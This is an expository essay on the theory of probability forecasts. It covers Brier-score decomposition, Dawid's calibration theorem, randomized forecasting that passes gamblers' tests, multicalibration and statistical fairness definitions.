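The better forecaster's predictive skill, measured against a forecaster who knows only the overall frequency, is 1 − 0.13/0.21, or 38%.

The score has two parts. If a forecaster says p on a set of days and it rains on a share a of them, his average squared error on those days is

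(p − a)² + a(1 − a).

The average of the first term over all days is his calibration score, which is zero if his stated probabilities match the frequencies. The average of the second term is his refinement score, which depends only on how well he sorts the days, not on the probabilities he attaches to them.

| Forecaster | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
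| Sorts correctly, says 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Sorts correctly, says 90% or 0% | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Says 70% or 10%, on days drawn by lot | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The overconfident forecaster who says 90% or 0% is badly calibrated but still much more useful than the one who always says 30%. He is also easy to correct. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows that anyone can correct him while the forecasts are still coming in, by replacing each stated probability with the frequency of rain so far on the days when he stated it. In the long run this removes his calibration score and keeps his refinement score.

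Calibration would not protect a bookmaker who offered fair odds on a 30% chance of rain every day. A customer who could sort the days correctly and staked according to Kelly's formula would double his money about every four days.

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated. Some studies of other people who stated probabilities found poor calibration.

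### Von Mises' axiom for forecasts

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), set forecasters a requirement much like the axiom of randomness. Someone selects days by any rule he likes, provided that he decides about each day before knowing its weather. On the selected days, as their number grows,

(share of days with rain) − (average forecast) → 0.

If the forecast is the same number every day, Dawid's condition is von Mises' axiom. But Dawid's rules may use everything the forecaster knows the day before, including the weather maps and the forecast itself. Selecting the days with a forecast close to 30% gives the usual test of calibration. Selecting the days after rain, or when the barometer is falling, gives stricter tests.

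Dawid imagined a forecaster who is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can arrange bets on which he is certain to lose. He proved that such a forecaster must believe, with probability one, that he will pass every test of this kind. The proof amounts to a series of bets. A gambler bets on rain on each selected day at the forecaster's own odds, but reduces his stakes, so that on the n-th selected day he gains

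(outcome − forecast) / n.

The forecaster considers each of these bets fair. The variance of the n-th bet is at most 1/(4n²), so the variance of the total is at most ¼ × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) = π²/24, or about 0.41. The total gain therefore converges to a finite value with probability one. But if it rained on the selected days 10 percentage points more often than forecast, the gains would add up to roughly 0.1 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), which grows without limit. So, with probability one, the difference between the frequency of rain and the average forecast on those days must shrink to zero.

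Dawid gives an example of a forecaster who is calibrated only in the usual sense. If it has rained on r of the first n days, the forecaster gives rain on the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the weather follows the chain in which each term repeats the last with probability 0.6. The forecasts approach 50%, and it rains on half of all days. But it rains on 60% of the days that follow rain, so the forecaster fails the test.

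The theorem made Dawid uneasy. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days to which a forecaster gave 30%. The sensible response is to say 20% in future. But a coherent forecaster has already taken this record into account in his latest forecasts, so he must attribute the gap to chance. If he corrects his forecasts, he admits that his original probabilities were wrong. Dawid preferred to correct them, and became less confident that coherence applies everywhere. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because no finite record contradicts a statement about a limit. He also argued that nobody could write down probabilities for all future weather and all future discoveries in meteorology, as the theorem assumes.

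### Probabilities without repeated trials

In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), Dawid turned the requirement into a definition of probability, allowing only computable rules for selecting days, as Church had done for von Mises' gambler. He proved that two forecasters who both meet the requirement for every such rule must agree in the long run.

To sketch the proof, suppose the first forecaster's probability exceeds the second's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. If both forecasters follow computable methods, a computable rule can select those days. The two average forecasts on the selected days differ by at least 0.1, so at least one of them does not match the frequency of rain.

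Each day can thus have its own probability without belonging to a series of similar days, which von Mises thought impossible. Van Fraassen (1983) also used calibration to try to justify probabilities for single events. He argued that the laws of probability are equivalent to a frequency requirement on a person's opinions. For instance, someone who every day gives rain 70% and dry weather 50% cannot be calibrated about both, since the two frequencies add up to 100%.

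However, Dawid's probabilities depend on the information the forecasters use. A forecaster with only past rainfall and one with satellite pictures may each pass every test based on his own information and still give different probabilities for tomorrow. Dawid later added that such probabilities are usually impossible to compute. Even forecasters with the same information need agree only in the limit. A forecaster who changes his forecast for next Tuesday from 20% to 90% still passes every test, because one day does not affect a limiting frequency. The definition therefore does not settle the probability of rain on any particular Tuesday, or Mr Smith's probability of dying.

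### Weather that contradicts every forecast

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, and Oakes proved it impossible in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). For any forecasting method, we can describe weather for which the forecaster is not calibrated. Suppose that when he gives a probability x of at most ½, it rains with probability x + ½, and when he gives a higher one, it rains with probability 1 − x. Then it rains 80% of the time when he says 30%, and 30% of the time when he says 70%. The true frequency never equals the forecast, so any probability he states infinitely often will be wrong.

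A computer does not help, as a version without any chance shows. Suppose it rains whenever the program's forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace this kind of argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. A gambler who bets all his capital on rain when the forecast is below 50%, and on dry weather otherwise, at least doubles his money every day, because he always bets on an outcome to which the program gives a probability of at most 50%.

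For every program that forecasts the weather, a second program can run it and generate the opposite of each forecast. The first program fails on this weather, even though the weather is computable and therefore perfectly predictable. This is von Mises' argument about formulas with the roles exchanged, because here we start with the forecaster and construct a sequence on which it fails.

### Hiding the forecast

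The weather can defeat the forecaster only if it depends on his forecast. He can prevent this by choosing the forecast partly at random, so that the weather is settled before anyone knows the forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra treated forecasting as a game against nature and proved that nature wins if the forecaster may not randomise. If he may, his calibration score becomes as small as he likes with high probability, whatever the weather.

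Foster and Vohra's method relies on regret, which is how much a forecaster would have lowered his error by replacing one stated probability with another. Suppose it rained on 20% of the days on which he said 30%. By the formula for the Brier score, saying 20% on those days would have lowered his squared error by an average of (0.3 − 0.2)², or 0.01. If no such replacement would have lowered his error, he is calibrated. Each day, Foster and Vohra's forecaster calculates his regrets over his past forecasts, then picks his next forecast at random, with the probabilities set so that, on average, he adds no more than a small amount to those regrets.

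Vovk and Shafer proved a more general result with a gambler in place of the regrets. Before each forecast, the gambler announces how much he will bet on rain at every forecast p. If his stake at p is S(p), he gains

S(p) × (outcome − p),

and a negative stake means that he bets against rain. Take a gambler who sets S = 1 for forecasts below 50% and S = −1 for all others. This is the gambler who got rich from the contrary weather. The forecaster tosses a coin and says 49.9% or 50.1%.

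| Weather | Gain if the forecast is 49.9% | Gain if the forecast is 50.1% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.501 | −0.499 | 0.001 |
| Dry | −0.499 | +0.501 | 0.001 |

The gambler gains only 0.001 on average whatever the weather, and the forecaster can reduce this gain by choosing two forecasts that are closer together.

Vovk and Shafer used John von Neumann's minimax theorem to show that the forecaster can do this against any stakes. If the forecaster knew that nature would send rain with probability q, he could forecast q, and every bet would be fair. By the theorem, if both sides may randomise, it makes no difference which of them has to reveal his plan first. The forecaster can therefore choose his forecasts at random in a way that works even though he doesn't know q, apart from a small error. He can limit the error to ε/2 on the first day, ε/4 on the second and so on, so that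 the total never exceeds ε. If the gambler still becomes rich, the forecaster's random numbers must have been bad.

One gambler can represent a list of tests by dividing his capital among them, as Ville's gambler did. The forecaster therefore passes tests that go beyond calibration, such as the law of the iterated logarithm. Vovk and Shafer thought earlier work on calibration stayed "too close to von Mises" because it left out such tests.

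They also questioned whether the forecaster needs random numbers. The gambler in the table has to distinguish a forecast of exactly 50% from one just below it, however small the difference, which no real measurement allows. With Akimichi Takemura, they showed that if his stake changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can keep him from gaining anything, without randomising. If the stake is positive at some forecasts and negative at others, it is zero at some forecast in between, and the forecaster chooses that one. If the gambler would bet on rain at every forecast, the forecaster says 100%, and if he would bet against rain at every forecast, the forecaster says 0%.

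### Groups of people as selection rules

Computer scientists now apply the same idea to forecasts about people, such as the probability that a patient will fall ill or that a borrower will not repay a loan. A program may be calibrated for the whole population but miscalibrated for some group within it. In 2018 Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which requires a program to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Membership of a group takes the place of a selection rule. The groups may include every one that a computation of limited size can pick out, which makes multicalibration a version of von Mises' axiom in which the gambler has limited computing power.

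It is possible to meet this requirement by repeated correction. Start by giving everyone 50%. Then look for a group in which the people with the same forecast have a different average outcome, and change their forecast to that average. If these people make up a share γ of the population and the forecast was wrong by d, the correction lowers the Brier score by γd². Suppose we correct only errors of at least 5 percentage points that affect at least 1% of the population. Each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The score began at 0.25 and cannot go below zero, so the process ends after at most 10,000 corrections, however many groups are on the list. (With limited data, the averages are themselves uncertain, and the corrections must allow for that.)

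In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues described a related requirement, outcome indistinguishability. For each person, the program tosses a coin that shows "ill" with the probability it has forecast. An auditor sees either the real outcomes or the tosses, and must say which they are. The forecasts pass if no auditor in a given class can do noticeably better than guessing. If the auditors see the person, the forecast and the outcome, the requirement is essentially multicalibration. Stricter versions also let them get the program's forecasts for other people or read its code.

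Suppose that among the patients to whom a program gives 30%, half really have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 50%. An auditor who can tell the two halves apart will find that 25% of all these patients are in the high-risk half and become ill. If illness is instead simulated from the 30% forecast, the figure is only 15%. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) generalizes this calculation. Among people with the same forecast, the difference an auditor can detect is at least the covariance between his estimate and their true probabilities, which is 0.10 here.

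In a 2025 journal article, Rabanus Derr and Williamson used von Mises' theory to interpret the three most common statistical definitions of fairness. Each definition requires some frequency to be the same in every sensitive group, such as men or women, as it is in the whole population.

| Definition | Frequency that must not depend on the group |
|---|---|
| Independence | The share of applicants whom the program expects to repay |
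| Separation | That share among applicants who do repay, and among those who do not |
| Sufficiency | The share who repay among applicants with the same prediction |

In von Mises' terms, the groups are the selection rules, and the predictions or repayments are the sequence to which they apply. A sequence is then fair to a set of groups exactly when it is random relative to them. Derr and Williamson concluded that choosing the rules is an ethical decision, because it determines which groups count. If everyone accepted Martin-Löf's definition of randomness as the only correct one, a random sequence would be fair to every group that a program can pick out. That would leave no room for debate about which groups deserve protection, though people have always argued about this.

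The choice of frequency matters as much as the choice of groups. A program that satisfies both independence and sufficiency gives the two groups the same mixture of predictions, and people with the same prediction repay equally often in both groups. The overall repayment rates must therefore be equal. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other repay, no program can satisfy both definitions.

The reference class problem also arises here. The philosopher Brian Hedden defended calibration within groups, arguing that without it, the same score would mean different things for members of different groups. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the inference from a group's frequency to what one person's score means. Suppose the predicted event happens to 30% of the men and 30% of the women who receive a score of 30%. It may still happen to 50% of the smokers and 10% of the non-smokers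 of either sex with that score. A male smoker's score then means one thing if we compare him with men and another if we compare him with smokers, and calibration by sex gives no reason to prefer the first comparison. Multicalibration reduces the problem by covering more groups, but somebody still has to decide which groups to include.

### Calibration and the record of a rival

Another way to judge a forecaster is by his regret, the amount by which his total error exceeds a rival's. Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Four Facets of Forecast Felicity*, showed that calibration and regret are nearly the same test. They imagined a gambler who may make any bet on which the forecaster does not expect him to gain.

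Suppose the forecast is 30%. One allowed bet costs 0.30 and pays 1 if it rains, so the gambler gains 0.70 or loses 0.30. A forecaster is calibrated if such bets do not make money over time. Another allowed bet pays the gambler fifty times the amount by which the forecaster's squared error exceeds that of a rival who says 31%. If it rains, the gambler gains 50 × (0.70² − 0.69²) = 0.695. If it doesn't, he loses 50 × (0.31² − 0.30²) = 0.305. The two bets are almost identical, and the difference shrinks as the rival's forecast approaches 30% and the multiplier grows. If one of them makes money in the long run, so will the other, up to a small error.

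Derr and Williamson also pointed out that when the gambler fails, we can say either that the forecasts are good for these outcomes or that the outcomes are random relative to these forecasts. Von Mises chose the second description, with a fixed probability in place of the forecasts. There are now many definitions of calibration for different purposes, and Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2026) compare several of them in *Three Types of Calibration using Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*.

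### Passing the tests without knowing anything

A forecaster who hides his forecasts can be calibrated without knowing any meteorology, even if the weather follows no law. Vovk and Shafer admitted that this makes it awkward to call his numbers predictions, and suggested that they may be descriptions of the past. The forecaster looks at where the gambler is about to profit from earlier errors and chooses a number that prevents it. Foster and Hart concluded that calibration does not test expertise, since anyone can achieve it. They recommended the Brier score, because a forecaster cannot lower his refinement score without sorting the days into wetter and drier groups. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% and one who correctly alternates between 100% and 0% are both calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.

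The objection is weaker when the tests are more demanding. Suppose we require calibration separately on the days when a skilled rival says 70% and on the days when he says 10%, and that it does rain on 70% and 10% of those days. On the 70% days our forecaster's calibration score is then zero, and his refinement score is at most 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. On the 10% days it is at most 0.09. His overall Brier score is therefore at most ⅓ × 0.21 + ⅔ × 0.09 = 0.13, which is the rival's score. He matches the rival's skill only because the tests include the rival's forecasts. If the tests use only past rainfall, passing them is no evidence that he could use a satellite picture.

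Vovk and Shafer thought we learn very little about a sequence from the claim that it follows some unknown probability distribution, because a forecaster can always produce probabilities that fit as he goes along. We learn much more if the whole distribution is stated in advance, as when a geneticist predicts the proportions of tall and short pea plants before growing them. Observations can refute such a prediction. If they do not, a forecaster who adjusts his numbers every day can pass the same tests only if his forecasts come to agree with the stated distribution.
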